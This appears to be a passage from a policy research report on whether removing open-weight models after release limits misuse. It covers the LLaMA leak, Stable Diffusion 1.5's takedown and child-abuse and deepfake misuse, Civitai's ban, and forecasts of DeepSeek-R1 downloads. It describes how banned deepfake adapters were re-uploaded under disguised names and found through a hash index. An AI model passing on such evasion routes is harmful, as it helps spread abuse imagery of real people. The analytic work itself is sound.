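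Weights continued to leak before their official release, or without one. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of its models, another failure by a trusted recipient. In July 2024, users of 4chan and Reddit shared what was reportedly the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights. This leak mattered less, because Meta published the model about a day later.

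### F and m when the notices went out

No one counted LLaMA's users, so any estimate of reach is rough. Presser's "thousands" of downloads might mean 5,000 people by 6 March. If at least 100,000 people eventually wanted the weights, which is plausible for one of the hub's most popular models, F was no more than 0.05. For casual users, m was probably about 0.95, because copies remained on the same hub and the torrents still worked. With F at 0.05, the first notice averted (1 − F) × (1 − m) = 0.95 × 0.05, or just under 5% of eventual access. If m was 0.8, the share was 19%.

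By 20 March, llama.cpp and Alpaca had attracted many more people, and there were many more copies. If we guess that F = 0.2 and m = 0.98, the second notice averted about 1.6%. Even these small shares overstate the lasting effect, because anyone the first notice stopped could get Llama 2 officially 134 days later.

Meta sent its first notice before most of the spread had happened. Sending it on the day of the leak, with F at zero and m still at 0.95, would have raised the averted share only from 4.75% to 5%. A capable misuser could use the torrent from the first day, so for him m was effectively 1 and neither notice averted anything. Meta's last real chance to keep LLaMA from him was before 3 March, when it was deciding who received the weights.

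## Stable Diffusion, 2022–2026: a safer version and a takedown after the model had spread

Stable Diffusion is a family of open-weight models that turn written descriptions into images. Stability AI, a London start-up, released the first version in August 2022 with researchers from the University of Munich and Runway, a New York company. People soon used it to make sexual images of children, and of real adults without their consent. Stable Diffusion has the longest record of documented misuse of any open-weight model. Stability AI released a safer version three months after the first. In August 2024, Runway took down version 1.5, the one most associated with abuse, and in 2025 the hosting site Civitai banned add-on files that let such models depict real people. By then, people had made many copies.

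Stable Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the user's words into numbers that guide each step. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), a comparison of three versions, puts the noise-removing part of version 1.5 at only 860 million weights. Stability AI designed Stable Diffusion from the start to run on a single graphics processor, whereas LLaMA ran on ordinary computers only after volunteers spent a week adapting it.

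### A filtered replacement

Stability AI released version 2.0 in late November 2022. According to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the training data was a subset of LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of captioned web images, with adult content removed by an automatic filter. The filter scores how likely each image is to be unsafe. Microsoft Azure's model page, *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, gives the cut-off as 0.1 and calls it conservative. A cut-off that low also removes many images that are probably harmless.

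Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the purpose of removing NSFW images was to protect children. A model that has learned to draw both children and adult content can combine them, even if no training image combined them. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that Mostaque thought an open model could safely contain children or adult content, but not both. Casper and colleagues also favour leaving dangerous scientific knowledge out of training data.

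Some users called the filter censorship. One Reddit user, quoted by Creative Bloq, thought end users should decide whether to make adult content. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for a model without restrictions. Users also complained that version 2.0 no longer imitated popular artists when prompted with their names, because Stability AI had replaced the text encoder with one that recognized fewer artists and celebrities. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, found the new pictures noticeably better, but switching meant giving up familiar prompts as well as adult content, so the filter was not the only reason to stay with version 1.5.

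The filter had also discarded so many pictures of people that the model became worse at drawing them. About two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1, a version of the model trained further on less strictly filtered data. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the looser filter still removed adult content but rejected fewer harmless images.

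Mostaque told critics that they could train adult content back into the model, and that adding material is much easier than removing it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of how companies' choices affect misuse, describes a possible remedy, a method published the same year that made image models resist up to 2,500 steps of further training on adult content while they could still learn from harmless images. The method would make a replacement version harder to undo, but would not affect existing copies of version 1.5.

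### How many people stayed with version 1.5

Nobody has counted the users of each version, but the evidence suggests that most people who wanted adult content ignored version 2. *Video Deepfake Abuse* counted search results for three adult terms and found 128 for version 2 models, at least 179,345 for version 1 models, and more than 300,000 for SDXL, a larger model that Stability AI released in 2023.

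An unpopular version would have few adult derivatives whatever its training data, so the proportion of derivatives that are adult is more informative than the number. This proportion was highest for SDXL, somewhat lower for version 1 and far lower for version 2, so the filter probably affected what people did with version 2. But it may not have reduced the total amount of adult content, because people who wanted to make it could choose another version. Stability AI has not disclosed SDXL's training data, so the reason for its high proportion is unclear.

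Version 1.5 remained popular for ordinary purposes too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, put its downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month, more than two years after version 2 came out. Version 1.5 and SDXL were the two most popular Stable Diffusion models on the site. *What Lurks Within?* (2025), a study of shared image models, found that version 1.5 was also the most common base for adapters on Civitai.

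Such persistence is unusual. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) found that most communities around open models move on to newer releases and only a few last. Incompatibility may partly explain why version 1.5 stayed in use. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 have different text encoders and internal dimensions, so adapters made for one do not work with the other. Users who switched to 2.1 could not use the large library of adapters made for 1.5.

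### Replacement versions of language models

Developers of language models often publish updated weights and leave the old ones online. Lambert and Brand's list of the ten most-downloaded models in each size class on 23 May 2026 includes several models alongside their updates.

| Earlier version | Downloads (millions) | Later version | Downloads (millions) | Later ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
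| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.5 | March 2025 update | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 | May 2025 update | 8.8 | 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 58.7 | v0.3 | 31.3 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3 | July 2025 Instruct update | 44.5 | 0.96 |
| Mistral Large, July 2024 | 5.0 | November 2024 update | 4.9 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 42.0 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 152.4 | 3.63 |

The DeepSeek updates have about a third as many downloads as the originals, partly because they have been available for less time. R1 had been on the hub for 488 days and its update for 360. But the originals also averaged more downloads per day. R1 averaged about 51,000 and its update about 24,000, while V3 averaged about 32,000 and its update about 12,000.

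The daily averages still favor the originals, because their totals include the surge of interest at launch. A fairer comparison would count both versions' downloads only from the update's release. If R1 already had more than 16 million downloads by 28 May 2025, its update has been downloaded more often than R1 since then, but totals recorded on a single day can't show whether it had.

Automated downloads can also inflate the counts. A script written to fetch the original model keeps downloading it until someone edits the script, even if nobody chose the old version over the new one. Lambert and Brand expect this inflation mainly for small models. R1 has 671 billion weights, too many for routine software tests, but a company that downloads it again whenever a server starts could still add many downloads.

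The other pairs cast doubt on a general rule. Llama 3.1 had more than three times as many downloads as Llama 3, so many users do switch when they see an advantage. But each older model still has millions of downloads, and the list overstates uptake because it omits updates too unpopular to reach the top ten. Developers usually release such updates to improve performance, which gives users a reason to switch. A replacement that only removes a harmful ability gives misusers no such reason, so m stays near 1 for them as long as the old version is available.

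### The training data and the removal of version 1.5

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. Outside experts confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024). LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Developers could use the cleaned version for future models, but it did not change models already trained on the original.

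David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw those models. His team had identified an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed this model from Hugging Face in late August 2024, after it had been public for about 22 months. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained and did not present it as a response to abuse. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) notes that Civitai had also hosted the model.

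Stability AI had asked Hugging Face to take down version 1.5 soon after Runway published it, calling it a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property. Hugging Face flagged the page and invited both companies to comment in public, as it later did with Meta's complaint about LLaMA, but Stability AI withdrew the request. Removing the model then would have preceded most of the downloads, but it might still have achieved little because the slightly older version 1 models were already public and were close substitutes.

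After Runway removed Stable Diffusion v1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, another account uploaded a copy there. Hugging Face lists the copy under the label "Legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models" and dates its last change to 7 September 2024, little more than a week after the original disappeared. When the user aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum why the old address no longer worked (*runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*), the reply gave the copy's address. One listing of the copy showed 2.36 million downloads.

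The 3 million monthly downloads that Hawkins and colleagues reported also date from after the removal. Many may be automated, but they cannot come from old scripts left unchanged, because the original address returned an error and someone had to enter the new one.

This removal failed mostly because of leak-through, since so many downloads were still to come. Suppose that half of the eventual users did not yet have the model, so F = 0.5, and that 98% of them found the copy or a substitute, so m = 0.98. The removal would then have averted 0.5 × 0.02, or 1% of eventual access. If the hub had also blocked copies under the same name, m might have been much lower for people who wanted this specific model. But they could still have used SDXL or Flux, an open image model that the German company Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, the same month Runway withdrew version 1.5.

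### Adapters that depict real people

A general image model may not know what a particular private person looks like. An adapter supplies that knowledge. Most image adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged. For a table of weights W, training produces two much narrower tables, B and A, and the adapted model uses:

new weights = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, together they contain 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Training only B and A takes less memory and time than training W, and the resulting file is easy to share.

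Hawkins and colleagues studied adapters and other derivatives that produce deepfakes, realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. They collected every model that its maker had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. These 34,439 models had been downloaded 14.9 million times, and 80% were LoRA adapters. Makers and tutorials described training an adapter with as few as 20 pictures, in about 15 minutes, on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

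Despite the tag, some of the people depicted were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a closer check of about 2,000 deepfake models for Stable Diffusion and Flux, 96% depicted women.

These are counts of models, and the number of images people made with them is unknown. Not every model was for sexual use. Makers tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", though Civitai's ban on sexual depictions of real people gave them a reason to avoid explicit labels. The study does not cover adapters that people shared privately.

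Removing version 1.5 could not have stopped this trade, because makers could use a different base model. The number of new celebrity models rose sharply in August 2024, when Flux came out, and nearly 2,400 appeared in December. In the researchers' sample from Civitai, Flux deepfake adapters had about 722,000 downloads after five months, nearly as many as the roughly 759,000 that Stable Diffusion deepfake adapters had after more than two years.

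### Civitai's ban and the re-uploads

In 2025, Civitai banned models of real people. Until then, its rules had prohibited sexual depictions of real people but allowed models that could produce them, as long as the examples on the model's page were not explicit.

Volunteers had saved many of the banned files and uploaded them to Hugging Face. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, they disguised the models with names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity on Hugging Face found nothing. A separate website let visitors look up a model by its old name, its former Civitai address or its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The site then showed what the model depicted and linked to the copies.

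The 5,000 files equal about a seventh of the number of celebrity models on Civitai at the end of 2024. This fraction is not the share that survived the ban, because more copies may exist elsewhere and the total on Civitai had probably grown before the ban. It suggests, though, that users did not re-upload the whole collection to Hugging Face. A casual user also had to know about the index to find the files, but could find the copy of version 1.5 under its familiar name.

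### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to get it removed, has monitored AI-generated abuse material since early 2023. Computing's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images on internet reaching "tipping point"* reported in 2024 that the IWF had found 6% more of this AI-generated material in six months than in the previous year. Almost all of it was on the open web rather than on hidden sites.

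| Period | AI-generated images | AI-generated videos | Reports containing AI material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,030 (implied) | 13 | 193 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | about 3,440 | 491 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | – | – |

The image count for 2025 comes from IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Those images made up 1% of all the abuse images IWF acted on that year. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a combined total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024, which implies about 7,040 in 2024. Nearly all of those must have been images, since Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* gives a figure of 13 videos for 2024. The numbers of reports come from IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

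The latest count of AI-generated child sexual abuse images, covering the first half of 2026, is 40% higher than the count for all of 2025 (bdnews24.com, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 count used in this comparison as 4,512, slightly below the figure in the annual data.

If the implied figure for 2024 is right, images fell by about a third in 2025, the first full year after Runway's removal. The removal probably did not cause the drop, because copies of the model were easy to find, videos increased more than two hundredfold, and images rose again in 2026. The shift to video was already clear in the first half of 2025, when the IWF found 1,286 videos, compared with two in the same months of 2024, according to The Japan Times.

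The IWF's published counts do not identify the model behind each image, which may be Stable Diffusion, a newer open model or a hosted service. The totals also depend on what the public reports and where analysts look, and one person can produce thousands of images. Stanford's 2023 finding and *Video Deepfake Abuse* provide better evidence about version 1.5. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites several studies to support its conclusion that version 1 models became the main tools for making non-consensual intimate images. Neither source gives version 1.5's share of the material found in 2026. The counts do show that the replacement version and the removal did not end this kind of abuse.

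Reports from children have risen too. A British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves removed received 420 reports of images the children believed were fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Not all of these fakes involved AI.

### Whether removal still deters casual users

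A takedown could be worthwhile even if every determined user gets around it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways to discourage harmful use: making it more difficult and credibly threatening to punish it. A takedown makes harmful use more difficult, which puts off casual users.

Civitai's record on child sexual abuse material gives this argument some support. The site had blocked 400 attempts to upload models intended to produce it, and was removing about five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for photorealistic depictions of minors, and concluded that removal can work when a site actively enforces its rules. An ordinary visitor to Civitai would not have come across such models, though offenders may have shared them elsewhere.

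A fairly small group of 2,804 accounts uploaded all 34,439 celebrity models, and one account uploaded 975 of them. Banning the most active accounts could therefore reduce what casual users find. But a small group can also undo a ban, as the volunteers who built the index did. How many casual users still get the models after a ban depends partly on how much work a few skilled people are willing to do for them.

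Even a small percentage reduction can prevent many downloads when demand is this high. Celebrity models on Civitai averaged about 570,000 downloads a month up to the end of 2024. At that rate, if 80% of later downloaders found another source after the ban, the ban would still have prevented about 115,000 downloads a month. The 80% is a guess, because nobody has measured how many people gave up. Some who did may have turned to "nudifying" services, which need no download and less skill.

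The argument is much weaker for the base model, because version 1.5 stayed on the same hub under nearly the same name, and a forum reply was enough to find it. Removal probably deters more people when the site also blocks re-uploads and when the file has no close substitute. Adapters for one person lack a close substitute more often than general image models do.

Unlike a takedown, criminal law can reach people who already have a copy. Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate child sexual abuse material. When the government announced the offence, it said that possessing such a model would also be a crime. The police still have to find the files, and a model on a private computer can produce images without contacting any outside service.

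## DeepSeek-R1, 2025: forecasts of adoption checked against the record

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its weights on 20 January 2025. It quickly became the most liked model in the hub's history, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*. A month after the release, three researchers published a forecast of its downloads that turned out to be more than fifty times too high. Such forecasts matter because calculating reach, F(t), requires an estimate of the eventual number of users, which is still unknown when a hub or developer has to decide whether to act.

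### A curve from citation research

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, borrowed their curve from research on how scientific papers collect citations. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, had derived it from three assumptions. Papers with many citations are more visible, so they attract new ones faster. Every paper's novelty fades. And some papers appeal to other scientists more than others do, a quality called fitness, which the researchers infer from the citations themselves. In symbols:

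rate of new citations = λ × p(t) × (c(t) + m)

Here c(t) is the total so far and λ is fitness. The fading of interest is p(t), a log-normal curve, which rises to a peak and then declines slowly. The constant m lets a paper with no citations get its first one, and has nothing to do with leak-through. Solving the equation gives:

c(t) = m × (e^(λΦ(z)) − 1), where z = (ln t − μ) / σ

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It rises from almost 0 when z is very negative, to 0.5 at z = 0, to almost 1 when z is large.

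Bhandari and colleagues define c(t) as the number of models fine-tuned from a base model within t months of its release. Wang and colleagues had set m to 30, roughly the number of references in a scientific paper. A fine-tuned model has no obvious equivalent of a reference list, so Bhandari and colleagues set m to 1.

The other three numbers differ from model to model. One of them, fitness (λ), sets the eventual number of derivatives at m(e^λ − 1). With m = 1, a model with a fitness of 6 eventually has 402 derivatives, and one with a fitness of 7 has 1,096.

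Immediacy, μ, determines when the growth comes. At t = e^μ, the exponent has reached half its final value, but a model with λ = 6 has only e^3 − 1, or 19, of its eventual 402 derivatives. Bhandari and colleagues describe μ as governing the time to peak adoption. For a popular model, though, nearly all the growth comes after e^μ, so e^μ should not be read as the end of the intervention window.

Longevity, σ, determines how spread out the growth is. As Φ rises from 16% to 84%, the model's age increases about sevenfold if σ = 1 and 55-fold if σ = 2.

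Bhandari and colleagues counted the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face month by month, using tags and model names to identify each one's parent model. They acknowledge that inconsistent labels hide some derivatives. They left out GPT-2 and the BERT models because Hugging Face dates them to March 2022, years after their release. Hugging Face did not provide past download counts, so the researchers recorded each model's total daily. Their project website gives the period as 2 September 2024 to 18 February 2025.

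### The fifty most fine-tuned models

The paper's table of results for the fifty models with the most derivatives is much less encouraging than its conclusion that the curve fits most models reasonably well.

| Fitted immediacy, μ | Number of models | Implied timescale, e^μ |
|---|---|---|
| No successful fit | 10 | – |
| Practically zero (below 0.00000001) | 27 | 1 month |
| 0.23 | 1 | 1.3 months |
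| 4.9 and 13.5 | 2 | 11 years and about 60,000 years |
| Above 64 | 10 | far longer than the age of the universe |

The ten failures include Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All ten have identical values (λ = 0.5, μ = 2, σ = 0.5), which are probably the fitting program's initial guesses, returned unchanged. Taken literally, these values mean that none of these popular models ever gets a derivative. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the failures to irregular growth, but the ten are also the newest models in the table. They were released between July and September 2024, so each had only about five to seven months of data. A hub or developer deciding whether to intervene would need forecasts for new, popular models like these.

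OpenAI's speech-recognition model whisper-small is one of the extreme cases. Its μ is 90.9, which implies a timescale of about 3 × 10^39 months, and its λ is about 295,000, which implies an eventual total with some 128,000 digits. Such a curve can still pass close to the observed points because it uses only the far left end of Φ, where a tiny fraction multiplied by a huge λ gives an ordinary exponent. The fit therefore describes the past but gives no usable information about the final total. The paper interprets the high λ and μ of several such models as a sign of an early surge, although by its own definition a higher μ means a later peak.

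The 27 values near zero suggest that the program hit a lower limit. One of them belongs to Google's gemma-7b, which has λ = 18.94 and σ = 4.59. At one month, ln t = 0 and Φ = 0.5, so the formula gives e^9.47 − 1, or about 13,000 derivatives. At twelve months, z = 0.54 and Φ = 0.706, which gives about 640,000. The eventual total would be about 168 million.

These numbers are impossible. Google released gemma-7b in February 2024, so its twelfth month was also the last month of the data. The download dataset then covered 714,018 models in total, and gemma-7b's derivatives would have made up 90% of them. For the small model Qwen1.5-0.5B, the same calculation gives 6.4 million derivatives after a year, twice the number of models on the entire hub in autumn 2026.

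Download counts also suggest that the formula predicts too many derivatives. In mid-2026, Google's *gemma 7b* page on Hugging Face showed 25,430 downloads in the previous month. The formula predicts about 90,000 new derivatives for that month, although making one normally requires downloading the parent model at least once.

The paper's plotted curves are supposed to use these same parameters, and the paper presents them as close matches to the observed counts. Those two claims can't both be true if t is in months. The paper may have mixed up its units. If t is in years, as in the citation research, gemma-7b has about 13,000 derivatives after its first year, which is high but possible. The table apparently lists models from most derivatives to fewest, with whisper-small just after Qwen1.5-7B, and years fit that order better. With t in years, the formula gives Qwen1.5-7B about 8,500 derivatives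 by February 2025 and whisper-small about 7,500. With t in months, it gives Qwen1.5-7B about 350,000 and whisper-small well over a million.

The derivative counts call for caution even with the units corrected. The top two models in the table are small Qwen models from early 2024. Lambert and Brand found that a spike in new derivatives in June 2024 was mostly spam that their filter had missed. A smooth curve of fading interest cannot represent such a burst.

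### Two futures from the same three months

Suppose a model has 10 derivatives after one month and 50 after three. Both curves below match those counts. Curve A has λ = 6, μ = 0.43 and σ = 1.68, and curve B has λ = 12, μ = 2.34 and σ = 2.78.

| Months since release | Derivatives on curve A | Derivatives on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 28 | 27 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 |
| 12 | 207 | 517 |
| 24 | 296 | 1,671 |
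| Eventually | 402 | 162,754 |

Early on, a model that is well on its way to a low adoption ceiling looks the same as one that has barely started toward a very high ceiling. A higher λ raises the whole curve, while a later μ and a larger σ hold back its early part, so the changes cancel out at first. In the second month, curves A and B differ by one derivative model, much less than the random variation in real monthly counts. Yet reach at three months is 12% on curve A and 0.03% on curve B. Someone deciding on a takedown at that point could not tell which curve the model was following.

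To account for this problem, Wang and colleagues calculated a range of likely future citation counts for each paper rather than extending a single curve. They fitted their model to five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s, and 93.5% of the papers were still within their range 25 years later. Bhandari and colleagues gave a single number for R1 rather than a range.

A later study, *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021), found that the method is least reliable for the most successful papers. It followed 4,669 physics papers for 50 years and grouped them by the shape of their citation histories. Papers in the slowest-building group had received only about 7% of their citations after two years, yet each had about a 60% chance of being in the top tenth overall. Their citation counts at two years did not distinguish them from other papers. The citation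 curve fit the first ten years very well but missed this group's 50-year totals by about 40% on average. R1 was a similar outlier, as the most liked model on the hub, so a good fit to its first weeks was weak evidence about its later adoption.

### The forecast of 1.3 billion downloads

Bhandari and colleagues also applied the curve to downloads. They report that it did not fit well for models released before September 2024, for which they had no data on the early months. The DeepSeek models came out after recording began. Using data from R1's first 20 days, they predicted that it would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of release, or by 5 April 2025.

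Lambert and Brand's total for R1 was 24.8 million on 23 May 2026, more than a year after that date. The forecast was 52 times higher.

Other totals show how implausible the forecast was at the time. The language models that Lambert and Brand track had 339 million downloads in total from November 2023 to the start of March 2025. Under the forecast, R1 alone would have had almost four times as many just five weeks later. That is also more than half of the 2.2 billion downloads that *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted for the whole hub over five years. To reach 1.3 billion in 75 days, R1 would have needed an average of 17 million downloads a day, about three times the daily rate of the whole Qwen family in February 2026.

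The two sources may count downloads differently, but none of the known differences comes close to explaining a 52-fold gap.

- **Period.** In *Model download statistics*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user was puzzled by totals that fell from day to day. The reply explained that the hub's default figure covers only the last 30 days. R1 was 20 days old, so its 30-day count and its lifetime count were the same.
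- **Revisions.** Lifetime totals can fall too, as another user recorded in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. The hub may therefore revise its counts after the fact.
- **Cleaning.** Lambert and Brand's filter for unexplained spikes could have removed part of R1's launch. To account for the gap, it would have had to delete 98% of the downloads.
- **Split files.** R1's weights fill many separate files. But Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub normally counts requests for one small settings file, precisely to avoid counting one download several times.
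- **Variants.** DeepSeek released several smaller models alongside R1, which Lambert and Brand list separately. Including them would not help much, because all of DeepSeek's models together had only 128 million downloads by January 2026.

Most of the error therefore probably lies in the forecast. The count depends on e raised to a power, so a modest error in the exponent produces a large error in the count. With m = 1, a total of 24.8 million corresponds to an exponent of 17.0, and 1.3 billion to 21.0. Overestimating the exponent by less than 25% therefore multiplies the count by 52.

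The choice of m may have made this worse. Bhandari and colleagues note that m has little effect on predictions as long as it is comparable to the average count. That holds for papers with a few dozen citations, but if m = 1, it is far from true for downloads, which run into the millions. They do not say whether they kept m = 1 for R1.

It also evaluates the DeepSeek curves on the same data used to fit them. A better test would have been to fit the curves without the last few days of data and check how well they predicted those days.

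### The Bass model and a real adoption record

Marketing researchers have long used another curve for new products. Frank Bass published it in 1969 to forecast sales of household goods such as refrigerators. It assumes that people adopt a product either because of outside influence, such as news and advertising, or because they imitate others who already have it:

new adopters per day = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

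M is the size of the market and N is the number of adopters so far, so M − N people are still without the product. Each of them has a daily chance p of adopting through outside influence, plus a chance from imitation that grows towards q as the product spreads. Starting from zero adopters, the total after t days is:

N(t) = M × (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

If q is larger than p, daily adoption starts low, peaks after ln(q/p)/(p+q) days and then declines, so total adoption follows an S-shaped curve. If p is at least as large as q, daily adoption is highest on the first day and declines from then on.

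The table compares Lambert and Brand's download milestones for DeepSeek OCR, a model with 3 billion weights that reads text from images, with a Bass curve and a citation curve. Both curves match the actual totals at days 14, 30 and 60 by construction, so only the rows for days 7, 90 and 180 test them.

| Days since release | Actual downloads (millions) | Average per day since previous row | Bass curve (millions) | Citation curve (millions) |
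|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.30 | 43,000 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 14 | 1.3 | 143,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 4.3 | 188,000 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 60 | 9.4 | 170,000 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 90 | 12.8 | 113,000 | 10.4 | 13.2 |
| 180 | 21.4 | 96,000 | 10.5 | 19.9 |

The Bass curve has p of about 0.005 and q of about 0.076, and it levels off at 10.5 million, half the actual total at day 180. Wang and colleagues found that the Bass model also underpredicts citations. Its 30-year forecast was too low by over two standard deviations for more than half of the papers they tested. In the model, new adoptions fall exponentially once most of the market has the product, whereas interest in a paper fades much more slowly.

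The citation curve's error here is only 3% at day 90 and 7% at day 180. Its form is therefore plausible for downloads, and R1's forecast may have failed mainly because it had too little data. DeepSeek OCR shows how much the length of the record matters when a forecaster has only the totals for days 7, 14 and 30. Lambert and Brand round the day-14 total to 1.3 million, so the true value could be between 1.25 and 1.35 million. The curve predicts 22 million downloads by day 180 and 40 million eventually if the lower value is used, but 14 million and 17 million if the higher one is used. An 8% difference in one early count thus more than halves the predicted final total, and R1's forecasters had ten fewer days of data.

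At least some open-weight models start slowly, though DeepSeek OCR's slow stretch lasted only about a week. Its average daily downloads more than tripled in the second week and were highest between days 14 and 30. Downloads of Qwen3.5-4B, another small model in Lambert and Brand's data, were still accelerating in its second month. These patterns may be consistent with Hugging Face's finding that engagement peaks almost immediately, because downloads include repeat requests and can keep rising after the number of new users starts to fall.

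If we take the 180-day total as final, DeepSeek OCR had reached 1.4% of its downloads after a week, 6% after two weeks, 20% after a month and 60% after three months. By this measure, a hub that acted within a month could still have affected most downloads. It could probably have affected a smaller share of people, because some downloads were repeat requests.

### Forecasting likes five days ahead

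Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models*, tried a more flexible method that does not assume one formula for every product. Their program is a diffusion model in the machine-learning sense, unrelated to the diffusion of products in marketing. Like Stable Diffusion, it works by removing noise, but it produces a plausible value for the next day instead of a picture. It then treats that value as real and generates the following day's. Repeating the whole process 100 times produces 100 possible futures, and their spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

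The program uses fixed facts about the product, the histories of similar products, and any daily data already available for the product itself. For language models, the fixed facts were the organisation, the approximate size, and whether users had to accept terms before downloading.

The researchers used a daily record of Hugging Face's trending list from July 2023 to June 2025. They chose 12 text-generating models, including R1, Llama 2 and Mixtral. A model can leave the list and come back, so they divided each model's history into unbroken periods on the list and kept the 24 periods that lasted at least ten days. Each method predicted five days of new likes from those of the previous five days.

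| Method | Mean error in daily likes (log scale) | Error in the peak (likes per day) | Error in the five-day total (likes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 55 | 180 |
| TiGo-ETS | 0.45 | 70 | 220 |
| Quantile regression forests | 0.49 | 78 | 240 |
| Bayesian nonparametric model | 0.52 | 85 | 260 |
| Bass model | 0.58 | 95 | 300 |

TiGo-ETS, the next-best method, combines forecasts based on the histories of earlier products. The new method's error of 0.38 on a log scale means its forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, a small improvement on 1.6 for TiGo-ETS and a larger one on 1.8 for the Bass model. The Bass model also came last in a separate test on sales of 86 Intel processors, where its mean error was about twice that of the new method.

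When Zhou and colleagues withheld the histories of similar models, their program's error rose from 0.38 to 0.43, compared with 0.40 when they withheld the fixed facts. Past launches therefore help make up for the shortage of early data, which was the main problem with the R1 forecast. A forecaster who knew how earlier models had spread would at least have been suspicious of the forecast of 1.3 billion.

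The test covered only 12 models, all well known, and every period began after the model had reached the trending list, so the results do not show whether the method can pick out a future success from thousands of obscure uploads. For each model, the program drew its comparisons from the other 11. The paper does not mention excluding models released later, although a real forecaster in 2023 could not have used R1's history to predict the spread of Llama 2. Five days is also a short horizon, since an error that is small over five days can grow large over 75.

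### Likes and misusers

Anyone with an account can publicly endorse a model with a like, whether or not they have downloaded it. R1 had more likes than any other model on the hub, but at least 27 of the language models in Lambert and Brand's lists had more downloads by May 2026. The most downloaded, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, had 207 million, over eight times as many as R1. R1 was famous but needed hardware that few people own, while small models are easier to run and are used in more automated systems.

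Likes are still a useful sign of ordinary interest. Liu (2025), in *Fine-Tuning*, studied 63,767 models in 14,581 families and found that derivatives get more downloads when the base model shows strong signs of quality, such as likes. A hub could reasonably use a forecast of likes to choose which new uploads its moderators examine first. If a derivative with its safeguards removed seems likely to trend, taking it down early would keep it from many casual users.

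Misusers are a tiny fraction of any model's audience, so they have almost no effect on the total number of likes that such a forecast predicts. They also have good reasons not to publicly like a model they intend to abuse. If their number doubled, or if they all arrived on the first day, the curve of likes would look the same, and a more accurate forecast of that curve would not help detect the change.

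There is a further difficulty even if misusers behave exactly like everyone else. Suppose that 50 capable misusers will eventually want a model, and that each obtains it at a random point on DeepSeek OCR's download curve, with day 180 as the end. The chance that at least one of them has it by time t is:

1 − (1 − F(t))^50

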